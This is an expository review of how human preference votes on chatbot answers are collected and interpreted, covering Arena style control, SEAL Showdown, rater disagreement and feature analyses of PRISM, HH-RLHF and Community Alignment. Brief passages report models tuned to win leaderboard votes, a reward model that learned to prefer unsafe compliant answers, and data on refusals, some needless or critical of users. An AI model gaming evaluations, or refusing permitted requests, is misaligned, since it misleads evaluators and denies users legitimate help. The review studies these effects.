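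Other evidence supports treating some of this disagreement as taste. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded longer answers, and that those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less. But the causes in the table are mostly matters of presentation, so even where disagreement is real, we may learn nothing from it about people's views on religion or authority.

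In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students judge 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two side by side. Two students judged each pair. Contrary to the common belief that comparisons are more reliable, agreement was about the same either way, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for comparisons. Most pairs that sharply divided students in one format did not do so in the other.

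Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that few pairs are inherently ambiguous. That may be too strong, because agreement between two raters is a poor test of whether a pair is divisive. If the public splits evenly over a pair, two randomly chosen people will still agree half the time.

Before training, developers often remove pairs of answers on which raters disagree. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar votes on each pair, dropped pairs where those votes were still far apart, and then dropped pairs whose average vote was close to zero. Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, but the higher figure covers only the pairs that remained.

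Without such a filter, a reward model's scores can hide a split between raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the combined ratings in HelpSteer2 and measured the gap it predicted between the two answers in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to strongly favor the answers one group preferred.

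### What side-by-side comparison changes

People can agree on a choice, feel sure of it and repeat it, even when they are responding to something they would care little about in ordinary use. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked students what they would pay for two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller, undamaged dictionary tended to offer more.

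Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people see both dictionaries, they can compare the numbers of entries, so they give entries more weight. He tested the idea with two job candidates, one with better grades and the other with more experience in an unfamiliar programming language. Students had said that grades were easier to judge alone. As he predicted, the experienced candidate got higher salary offers when students saw both candidates, but the candidate with better grades got higher offers when each student saw only one.

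Values such as fairness can lose weight in the same way. Hsee describes an earlier experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White in which people considered settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. One gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each side $500. Most people preferred the $600 settlement when they compared the two, but rated the equal one higher when they saw each alone. People can easily dislike an unequal split without seeing an alternative, but the extra $100 is only noticeable when they compare the settlements.

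Psychologists call a difference between two options alignable if both can be placed on the same scale, such as length or number of headings. If one reply mentions God and the other suggests a walk, they share no scale, so the voter has to decide how much each matters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters agreed more about how alike two answers were in form than about how alike they were in meaning. They were judging similarity, not voting, but if form is also easier to compare during a vote, it may matter more there than when a user sees one answer alone.

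Dsouza and Kovatchev ran the closest test with chatbots. Students' side-by-side choices matched the preferences implied by their separate scores only 60% of the time. The two conflicted in 12% of cases, and the rest involved a tie. No student judged the same answers twice in the same format, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency.

Showing answers one at a time isn't a complete solution. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged sets of dishes separately rated a set of 24 intact pieces above a set that had the same 24, 7 more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When people saw the sets side by side, they preferred the larger one, which is the more sensible choice. A review by Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein found such reversals in many studies. Chatbot users usually see one answer, so separate ratings are closer to real use, but they may not reflect advantages that are obvious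 only in comparison.

### When lower agreement is informative

Suppose half the raters are devout and half are secular. Religious content raises a reply's score by 3 for devout raters and lowers it by 3 for secular ones, and a cluttered layout lowers it by 6 for everyone. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these results for three pairs of replies to the grieving user.

| First reply and second reply | Devout raters choosing the first | Secular raters choosing the first | Two random raters agree | One rater repeats the choice |
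|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-copies | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Religious and secular, same layout | 95% | 5% | 50% | 91% |
| Religious but cluttered, and secular but tidy | 5% | under 1% | 95% | 95% |

A devout rater and a secular rater want opposite things from the content of the last pair, but they agree 95% of the time because both dislike the clutter. A developer looking for clear preferences would keep this pair. If the developer then removed the clutter, agreement would fall to 50%, and the votes would be far better evidence about the raters' religious views.

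Asking the same people to choose again can distinguish a pair of religious and secular answers from a pair of near-copies. Raters with opposed values repeat their choices, while raters with no preference don't do so consistently. But consistent choices don't show which value people are judging by. People with stable preferences about length could be just as consistent when choosing between a short answer and a long one.

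HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one rater per prompt, so they can't show directly how people divide over a particular pair of answers. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for some prompts, and Zhang and colleagues also collected many votes from each person, a median of 67 comparisons against 19 in PRISM. Researchers can therefore check whether people who choose a traditional reply on one prompt tend to do so on others. If they do, the split probably reflects a lasting difference between people, even though nobody voted on the same pair twice.

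## Separating style from substance in arena votes

Arena has one of the largest collections of votes comparing different models' answers. Its visitors had voted more than 4.2 million times by October 2025, according to *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an economic study of the site's data. But answers from two companies' models usually differ in length, layout and tone as well as in content. Anyone using the votes to learn what people value has to work out which of these differences decided them.

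### From a battle to a score

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

The site calls each comparison between two anonymous, randomly chosen models a battle. The visitor can ask follow-up questions before voting for one model, for a tie, or for "both bad". The site then reveals the models' names, and later votes don't count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site also drops conversations in which a visitor tries to find out which model is answering, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. But a model's style is still visible, and a later section covers classifiers that can recognise a model by its prose.

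After a vote, the visitor can continue the conversation with two new models, both of which see the winning answer from the previous round. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that this affects the results. Gemini models won less often in later rounds, but the drop was smaller when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model. About 70% of votes come from first rounds.

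Arena ranks the models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes with logistic regression, which gives each model one score, β. Leaderboards usually convert these scores to a scale borrowed from chess, on which a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them that aren't ties.

Every answer reflects its model's values, skill and style, but the regression gives each model only one score. If a model that writes short religious replies beats one that writes long secular replies, its higher score doesn't show whether voters preferred the religion, the brevity or the quality of the writing.

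The scores also average over many kinds of prompts, most of which have little to do with grief or religion. In LMArena's 2025 data, about 26% of prompts involved coding. Caoui classified only 4% of English battles as casual conversation, the category closest to the grieving user's message.

The site publishes some of its battles with the full text of both answers, so researchers can examine the answers behind the scores. Caoui used two such datasets, with about 106,000 battles from summer 2024 and 136,000 from April to July 2025.

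The main text leaderboard no longer uses the plain formula by default. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the ranking of late October 2026 as "style control, default view". The leaderboard for models that search the web went back to the plain formula in August 2025, after Arena noticed that style had different effects on that leaderboard. Some newer rankings don't rely mainly on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, uses signs such as whether people download a model's files or ask it to try again.

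### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, introduced style control in August 2024. Many people had wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes how the group added measurements of style to the regression:

P(left model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_left − β_right + γ · z)))

Here z is a list of style differences between the two answers, and γ is a list of weights showing how much each difference affects the vote. The regression estimates the weights and the model scores together. The first version measured length in tokens and counted headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the difference is

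(left amount − right amount) / (left amount + right amount)

which the group then normalised so that the weights could be compared. If one answer has 520 tokens and the other 500, the difference is 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02. If the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20 / 60, or about 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but a reader will hardly notice it in the long answers, while one of the short answers is twice as long as the other.

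The table gives the estimated weights when the regression included both length and layout, and when it included only one of them.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and layout | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. If two models have equal scores, an answer that is one unit longer on the normalised scale should win about 56% of the time. An answer with a one-unit advantage in lists should win less than 51% of the time.

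For example, suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. If A's answers are always longer by 1.2 units, length accounts for 0.30 of that gap (1.2 × 0.249). If the answers were equally long, the gap would be 0.11, and A would win only about 53% of votes.

This pair alone couldn't have provided the weight for length, because the two models always differ in the same way. The regression can estimate it because Arena has many models and prompts, and a model that usually writes more than its opponent sometimes writes less.

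Adjusting for style changed the rankings considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from joint 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from joint 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. A feature with a small weight can still greatly affect a particular model's rank. Adjusting for layout alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, compared with only two for length alone.

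The adjusted score includes everything about a model that the four features leave out, such as its accuracy, humour, warmth and values, so it does not measure substance alone. LMSYS acknowledges that the choice of features is partly a matter of interpretation, and suggests that words associated with refusals could also be adjusted for.

Researchers could use the same method to study values directly. For example, they could rate how religious each answer is and add the difference between the two ratings to z. The weight on that difference would then estimate how much voters like or dislike religious content on average. This would only work if enough battles paired a religious answer with a secular one, which is unlikely given how similar the models' values seem to be.

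### Tone and emojis

In 2025 Arena extended style control to emojis and sentiment (the emotional tone of an answer). Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted answers into five groups, from very negative to very positive. Its instructions were to judge the chatbot's manner and ignore how happy or sad the topic was.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the rankings and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Positive answers kept their advantage when the researchers removed the layout features from the regression.

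Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some visitors who ask for rudeness, for example with the prompt "Roast me", and prefer a model that plays along. So whether users like a tone depends on the conversation. A grieving user, for example, might well dislike the cheerfulness that wins votes elsewhere.

The 64% figure is a simple count of wins, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tone. The models that write cheerful answers may also be better or write longer answers. Caoui's regression accounts for these differences. In its simplest version, a positive tone has a weight of 0.177 compared with a neutral one, enough to win about 54% of votes between otherwise equal answers. The two analyses use different tone categories and periods, but the comparison suggests that tone itself explains only part of the raw advantage.

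### Models tuned to win votes

Developers follow the arena rankings closely, so they have a reason to match the style voters like. The best-known dispute concerns Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental, which Meta entered in spring 2025. After people questioned its results, the site released more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also added the publicly released version of Maverick to the site and tightened their rules.

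Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. The site let some companies test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores makes a model look better than it is, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical versions each get a score with a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

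If the versions differ in style, the company also ends up choosing the style that arena voters like best. New votes would correct for the effect of luck on the score, but not for this selection of style. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's current policy, still allows companies to test several versions before release. It marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in, which deals with the luck. Singh and colleagues had wanted the site to publish every score and limit each company to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time.

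Companies can also train on the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The researchers describe this as overfitting to the arena. It could also mean the model learned what arena users want, which would be an improvement if other people want the same. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which has entered its own models on the leaderboard.

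Answers have moved towards the style that wins votes. In Caoui's data, the average answer grew from 563 tokens and 6 bold passages in 2024 to 995 tokens and 18 bold passages in 2025. The share of answers with emojis rose from 2% to 15%, and the share with a positive tone from 12% to 18%. Training on votes may be one cause, but the models and the prompts changed in other ways too.

If every company settled on the same winning style, the votes would become better evidence about content, because the two answers in each pair would no longer differ in style. This hadn't happened by mid-2025. For instance, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in roughly 30% to 40% of their answers, while Anthropic's models rarely used them.

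### When a longer answer is a better one

Style control uses existing votes, not an experiment that varied the style of answers. LMSYS warns that length may correlate with quality for reasons the regression doesn't include. A model that works through a maths problem step by step will write a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. The regression attributes to length some of the votes the model won through its reasoning, which lowers the model's score.

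The table of weights contains a small example of this. The weight for lists is 0.111 when the regression leaves out length and 0.031 when it includes length. Long answers tend to have more lists, so when the regression leaves out length, the weight for lists includes some of the effect of length. The weight for length may likewise include some of the effect of completeness, which nobody measured.

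*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines this problem in compar:IA, a French arena. Either good layout sways voters regardless of content, in which case style control removes a bias, or better models organise their answers more clearly, in which case style control removes part of what makes them better. The study finds a correlation of −0.98 between how much formatting a model uses and how its rating changes after style control. This correlation does little to show which explanation is right, because style control subtracts an amount that depends on formatting, so the models that format most will lose most under either one.

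Even after the adjustment, higher-rated models used more formatting, with a correlation of 0.46. As the study acknowledges, this also fits both explanations, because the ratings come from the same votes.

### Votes during ordinary conversations

SEAL Showdown, a rival leaderboard from the data company Scale AI, collects its votes differently. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people use a chat application with whichever model they like, and it occasionally offers them a comparison between an answer from that model and one from another, with both models' names hidden. They can decline only before seeing the answers, so they can't skip a comparison because the answers look too alike or too dull.

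People vote in the middle of conversations they started for their own reasons. About 60% of participants voted three times or fewer, which suggests that few are leaderboard enthusiasts. Participants aren't typical of the public, though, as 89% have been to college and their median age is 31.

Style affects votes here too. When one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer one won 67% of the time and the shorter one 20%, with the rest ties. Scale AI's regression includes terms for length, layout, loading time and the model the person was already using. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first without the style adjustments and fourth with them, mainly because it writes long answers.

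Scale AI also found that voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. Caoui found that reasoning models were less popular than their test scores would predict, and attributed this to their slowness. Scale AI's finding counts somewhat against that explanation, since Scale AI measured loading time, which the arena data don't include.

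But voters may prefer slow answers because models that reason for longer give better ones. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from 2nd to 7th. The adjustment may have partly penalised the model unfairly for useful reasoning, much as adjusting for length can penalise completeness.

The case for adjusting is a little clearer with o3. Its answers often reached Showdown as plain text because the interface Scale AI used to access the model didn't format them consistently. The lack of formatting therefore probably had more to do with the interface than with the quality of o3's thinking. Adjusting for layout alone raised o3 from 9th to 5th.

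Scale AI has also tried to make it harder to tune models for its leaderboard. It ranks only publicly available models and doesn't sell or share data similar to its ranking votes until at least 60 days after collecting it. The ranking votes themselves stay private, so outside researchers can't examine them for evidence about values.

Arena has since adopted part of Showdown's approach. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started counting those votes. They showed two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers. Arena now adjusts for both the same way it adjusts for style.

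### Style as a matter of taste

Caoui treats style as one of the things people want from a chatbot, whereas the methods described so far try to remove it from the scores. The idea draws on a distinction economists make between products. Two phones differ vertically if nearly everyone agrees which is better, as with longer battery life, and horizontally if the choice depends on taste, as with colour. Chatbots differ mostly vertically in ability and mostly horizontally in tone and layout.

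Caoui's model adds up the weighted features of an answer, as style control does, but lets the weights vary from person to person. It also includes the AI model's results on standard ability tests. The estimates show how much people's tastes differ.

| Feature | Average weight | Spread between people | Implied share who dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores 10 points higher | 0.36 | 0.06 | almost none |
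| Longer answer | 0.49 | 1.18 | 34% |
| More bold text | 0.24 | 0.61 | 34% |
| A table | 0.36 | 0.86 | 34% |
| Emojis | 0.16 | 0.81 | 42% |

The spread is a standard deviation, and the last column is calculated from Caoui's assumption that tastes follow a bell curve. Almost everyone prefers the more capable model, but over a third of people would rather not have emojis, even though emojis win votes on average. Style control uses a single weight for each feature, so it can't distinguish a feature that nobody cares much about from one that some people love and others hate.

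These estimates are less certain than they look in the table. Learning one person's tastes requires many votes from that person, but the 2024 data contain only about two per user. The 2025 data identify sessions instead of people and have even fewer votes per session. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the assumption that people's tastes follow a bell curve.

Tastes also depend on the request. Caoui found that tables helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance, and could put people off in writing tasks. The weight on test scores varied more between prompts than between people, while the weights on layout, readability and tone varied more between people. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn about individuals from comparisons of different models, although they would be learning how people like answers to look and sound.

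Caoui also estimates how much users gained from the new models that appeared between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater ability accounted for 61% of the gain overall and 71% of the gain in coding. For practical guidance, 44% to 47% of the gain came from features such as tone, readability and layout. Caoui counts length as style, so the share attributed to style probably includes some improvements in completeness.

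On this view, a leaderboard adjusted for style discards real preferences. A mourner may prefer a few plain sentences to a bulleted list of coping strategies, and a company would benefit from knowing that, though it shouldn't mistake this for a preference about religion.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

The direct way to separate style from content is to rewrite an answer in another style and have people vote on both versions. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and layout, and *What Wins a Vote?* still called for such an experiment in October 2026.

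*JudgmentBench* (2026) comes close to separating length from quality. It used answers generated to differ in quality, but the better answer was almost always longer, so people could have been responding to either property. They picked the better answer 66.9% of the time overall and 64% of the time when the two answers were closest in length, which suggests that length wasn't the main reason for their choices.

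The researchers then reversed the lengths. They asked the same model to write a new, longer version of the weaker answer, and had the original judges compare it with the better one, in random order. If the reversal changes only the effect of length, half of any fall in the better answer's win rate measures that effect. But a longer answer usually makes more points, and the researchers acknowledge that their calculation can't separate a bias towards length from a real gain in quality.

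Researchers could apply a similar design to values. Suppose someone writes short and long versions of both the religious and the secular reply to the grieving user, and shows different voters different pairs. The long religious reply beats the short secular one 73% of the time, while the short religious reply and the long secular one split the votes evenly. In the Bradley-Terry formula, these results correspond to score gaps of 1 and 0.

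If the effects of religion and length add up, religion contributes half the sum of the two gaps, or 0.5, and length contributes half their difference, also 0.5. The religious reply should then win about 62% of votes when both replies are equally long. Pairing the two short replies would test that prediction. A very different result would mean that length helps one kind of reply more than the other.

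Layout would be the easiest feature to test, because a program can remove header and bold formatting without changing a word. Tone is much harder to test. For example, it may not be possible to make a reply to a grieving person warmer without changing what it offers them, since for many people warmth is a large part of what they are asking for.

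## What preference datasets can measure and what they record

A regression like Arena's can only test features that somebody thought to include. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used software to find the features in seven preference datasets. They distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference for a feature is measurable if the two answers differ on that feature in enough of a dataset's pairs for votes to reveal something about it. It is expressed if the feature predicts which answer people chose.

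The prompts and answers in a dataset determine which preferences it can measure, before anyone votes. If many pairs contrast a religious reply with a secular one, the dataset can measure a preference about religion, even if voters split evenly and show no preference as a group.

### Finding the features

The method has three steps. First, software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A reader can't interpret the individual numbers, so the researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each dataset's differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each list of differences from only a few features. This one has 32 features and uses about four per pair, so it has to learn features that recur across many pairs. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more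 of it and negative if answer B does.

Second, GPT-5 writes a short phrase, such as "uses emojis", describing how the answers differ in five pairs where a feature is strong. A smaller model then judges which answer fits the phrase better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers keep a feature only if these judgments correlate reliably with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. The average correlation was 0.33, so the phrases describe the features only roughly, and Movva and colleagues advise reading the underlying pairs too.

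Neither step uses votes, so a developer could check what a set of candidate answers can measure before paying anyone to compare them.

The third step brings in the votes, with one regression for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The weight β shows how well the feature predicts votes between equally long answers. The researchers report β as a change in win rate, so +20% means that A wins about 60% of the time when it has more of the feature and about 40% when B does.

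Unlike Arena's own regression, this one has no term for which model wrote each answer. If better models also use more headings, the estimate for headings includes some of the effect of model quality. When features tend to occur together, the regression can also attribute the effect of one to another. Movva and colleagues say that their features only correlate with people's choices, but they point out that a model trained on the votes can learn a feature whether or not it caused those choices.

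### How much the features explain

The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, and kept only English conversations. They scored predictions of the remaining votes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model that read the full text averaged 0.766. Averaged over five datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing.

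The share was 93% for arena votes, 77% for PRISM and only 30% for HH-RLHF. A few simple features therefore predict arena votes almost as well as a small reward model does. But that reward model scored only 0.716 on the arena votes, so neither method explains most of what determines an individual vote.

Many voters in Community Alignment explained their choices, which allows another check on the features. An AI judge compared 5,000 explanations with the four features most active in each pair, and 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of them. When the researchers substituted four random inactive features, 33.3% did. The judge ignored direction, so an explanation praising a mention of AI would match a feature for leaving AI out. The result therefore shows that the features often identify the right topic, but not that they correctly identify the voter's opinion of it. Three outside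 machine-learning researchers also reviewed 47 features and found all of them understandable and 41 helpful.

### The same instruction and different answers

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed participants to start conversations about their values. PRISM had 21 models answer independently, while Community Alignment had one model write several answers at once, expressing diverse values. The table shows some of the features the method found in each dataset.

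| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Share of pairs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Informs, instead of refusing or replying very briefly | 23% | +44% |
| PRISM | Withholds opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | 10% | +9% |
| Community Alignment | Cultural or spiritual reflection instead of practical detail | 27% | −25% |
| Community Alignment | Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | 20% | +17% |
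| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | 16% | −48% |

PRISM's answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. When asked about abortion, one model might give information and another might decline to discuss it. Community Alignment's answers were more consistent in style and differed more in content and values. Some recommended luxury and others thrift, and only some stressed community or technology.

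Community Alignment is therefore better suited to studying the traditional and secular values discussed earlier. Answers that recommended traditional, cautious choices won about 58% of the time against equally long alternatives, so these English-speaking voters leaned somewhat towards a kind of answer that models rarely give by default. PRISM has a feature for discussing religion neutrally, but votes on it show how people want a model to discuss religion, not whether they would welcome religious comfort.

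PRISM's use of many models also produced some comparisons of little use. Chen and colleagues removed 670 PRISM answers of one or two words, mostly from a single model. Movva and colleagues found that answering only "yes" lowered the win rate by 32%, and those answers probably came from the same model. This tendency does distinguish one model from the others, but votes against it show little more than that people want a fuller answer. Chen and colleagues also found that length, formatting and refusal language were associated with PRISM ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities participants had called important.

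This comparison can't show whether the number of models or the request for diverse values made the difference, because both changed at once. The prompts differed too. Only 2,447 of the 7,978 PRISM conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed were about the participant's values, and the rest were about controversial topics or whatever the person liked. PRISM's models also date from 2023. (Milli worked on both Community Alignment and the study that compares it with PRISM.)

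The answers in HH-RLHF came from versions of one company's model, without a request for diverse values, and they too differed mainly in tone, refusals and clarifying questions. Such differences evidently don't require 21 models. This slightly supports the idea that the request for diverse values mattered more than the number of models, but HH-RLHF also had different tasks, including attempts to provoke harmful replies.

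A dataset may contain a feature that isn't on the list. When the researchers allowed 128 features instead of 32, the number of clear and distinct features found in Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72. A few pairs about religious comfort could easily go unnoticed among thousands about other things.

### What voters rewarded

Headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate in the arena by 19%. Refusing the user's request lowered it by 31%, so a refusal would lose to an equally long answer about two times in three. Cautious, noncommittal wording lowered the win rate by 21%, and leaving out sexual content or roleplay lowered it by 14%.

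Layout also mattered in Community Alignment, even though one model wrote all the answers. Using prose instead of lists had the largest effect of any feature, and answers in prose won only about 26% of the time. Asking the model for diverse values adds contrasts in content, but it doesn't stop layout from affecting people's votes.

Preferences about layout also varied the most between voters. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each person and found that about 18% preferred paragraphs to lists, unlike the majority. The same calculation suggests that about 11% preferred cultural or spiritual reflection to practical detail, a preference that varied with voters' politics. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes would learn to avoid such reflection, although a minority apparently likes it.

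Personal weights improved predictions only slightly. Giving each person their own weight for paragraphs raised the prediction score by as much as 1.1%, with up to 16 conversations per person. In PRISM, where people had a median of six conversations, Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

### The same feature in different datasets

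Each dataset has its own features, so Movva and colleagues chose 12 general ones and had an AI judge look for them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Some effects changed direction:

- Flippant jokes helped an answer in the arena and on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF.
- An informal tone helped in the arena but had the largest negative effect of any of the 12 features in PRISM.
- A critical stance that stressed harms helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment.

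These reversals may reflect differences between the datasets rather than opposed values among the groups. The Reddit data consist of comments that people wrote and other users upvoted, so a joke there comes from a person and reaches an audience that may enjoy it. A joke in HH-RLHF came from a 2022 chatbot and may have been worse. People also make different requests in each setting, and someone who likes jokes on Reddit may not want one when asking a chatbot for help.

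Developers often combine several datasets to train one model. The researchers warn that opposite preferences may then cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

### Reversing the votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues read the arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. In most, one model refused a sexual or otherwise harmful request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the compliant answer. The researchers then reversed the votes in up to 1,000 of these pairs, so that the refusal counted as the winner, and trained a reward model on the altered data.

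Trained on the original votes, the reward model chose the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25%, because it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 votes, a fairly small correction, raised its accuracy to 46.2% without clearly changing its scores for other abilities such as maths and following instructions.

The same correction changed the model rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even match into one it would win about 66% of the time, and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Newer models that had done well in the arena tended to lose points, which suggests they refuse less often.

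The altered votes may be better for training a safe chatbot, but they no longer record what arena visitors chose. Some of the reversals are debatable. One refused request was for a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor that hinted she had eaten the other passengers. Many people would consider that harmless dark humour. A developer who reverses such a vote replaces the voter's judgment with their own, and should say so when presenting the results.

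### Reading a vote against a refusal

A vote against a refusal could express a value, such as the belief that adults should be able to read what they like. There is some support for this in arena voters' preference for answers with sexual content, which stayed just as strong when the researchers removed every pair containing an outright refusal. The voters evidently liked the content and weren't only punishing models for refusing.

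The vote could also reflect who uses the site. Arena visitors write their own prompts, so the people who see models refuse to write sexual stories are those who want them, and their votes shouldn't be treated as the public's view of such refusals. What visitors came to do may matter more than their demographic background. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which draws on more than 100,000 comparisons between pairs of models, reports that demographics account for about 1% of how people judge, though that figure covers judgments in general, not refusals specifically.

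Whether people want a refusal also depends on the prompt. A person might want a model to refuse to help with a burglary but be annoyed when it refuses to write a murder mystery. The method can't easily separate these cases because its features come from the answers alone. The refusal feature also covers more than outright refusals. It appears in 16% of arena pairs, but an AI judge found outright refusals in only 8.8%. The −31% figure therefore averages over justified refusals, needless refusals and evasive answers.

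In HH-RLHF, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests did 14% worse than refusals. Crowdworkers were often assigned to provoke harmful replies and identify the more harmful one, so some of the apparent preference for refusals comes from the question they had to answer. Arena users, whose preferences look like the opposite, were in a different position.

Voters may also object to how a model refuses. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 70% of the reasons models gave for not complying with requests were ethical, that 23% of refusals gave no reason, and that refusals typically criticised the request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that people in earlier studies generally preferred refusals with an explanation and alternatives. Someone could accept a refusal but dislike the criticism that comes with it. To separate these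 reactions, a researcher could show voters two refusals of the same request, one critical and one polite, alongside an answer that complies.

### When an answer loses because it is off topic

In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34%. The examples suggest that voters preferred answers that dealt with the request. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, one answer began by saying that sustainability should come first and suggested renting or buying second-hand. When a beginner asked how to build a website, one answer recommended first considering its environmental impact. This is a simpler explanation than voters caring little about the environment, especially since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

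Other features fit this explanation. Answers did better when they didn't emphasise community (+20%), technology (+19%) or money (+14%). This is probably because the model's instructions asked for diverse values and it often worked in a theme that distracted from the answer, rather than because voters disliked all three themes. Such distractions are a drawback of the method that gave Community Alignment its contrasts in values.

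Irrelevance probably isn't the whole explanation. The effect of sustainability also varied with voters' politics and country, which would be hard to explain if the theme were equally irrelevant to everyone and nothing else mattered.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF Is a Social Science Problem* that researchers should establish what votes measure before combining them. They distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes (answers from people with no real opinion), preferences that people construct on the spot, and artefacts of how the researchers asked. If people seemed to dislike sustainability only because it appeared in fashion advice, that dislike would be an artefact.

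This association could still do harm in training, because a reward model might learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks how to reduce a factory's emissions. Movva and colleagues suggest generating answers that guard against such associations. For example, a developer could include more prompts where the environment matters, so that answers that mention it are sometimes preferred.

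The same problem could affect the study of religious comfort. The feature for cultural or spiritual reflection combines reflection with a lack of practical detail. A voter planning a holiday may reject such an answer because it doesn't name any hotels. To learn what mourners want, a researcher would need prompts from mourners and religious replies that are as practical as the secular ones.

### Asking a language model for the reasons

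Two other methods start from the votes and have a language model suggest reasons for them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) shows a model each pair with its vote and asks for principles that would explain the vote, such as "select the more polite output". It then groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset, and the method keeps those that best reproduce the votes.

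Their results also show that preferences differ between datasets. The principle of favouring neutrality over information agreed with 58.0% of the PRISM votes to which it applied, but only 40.8% of such votes in the arena data. It applied to 46.2% of PRISM pairs and 10.2% of arena pairs, so a smaller share of the arena data could be used to measure this preference. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of principles may explain the same votes equally well.

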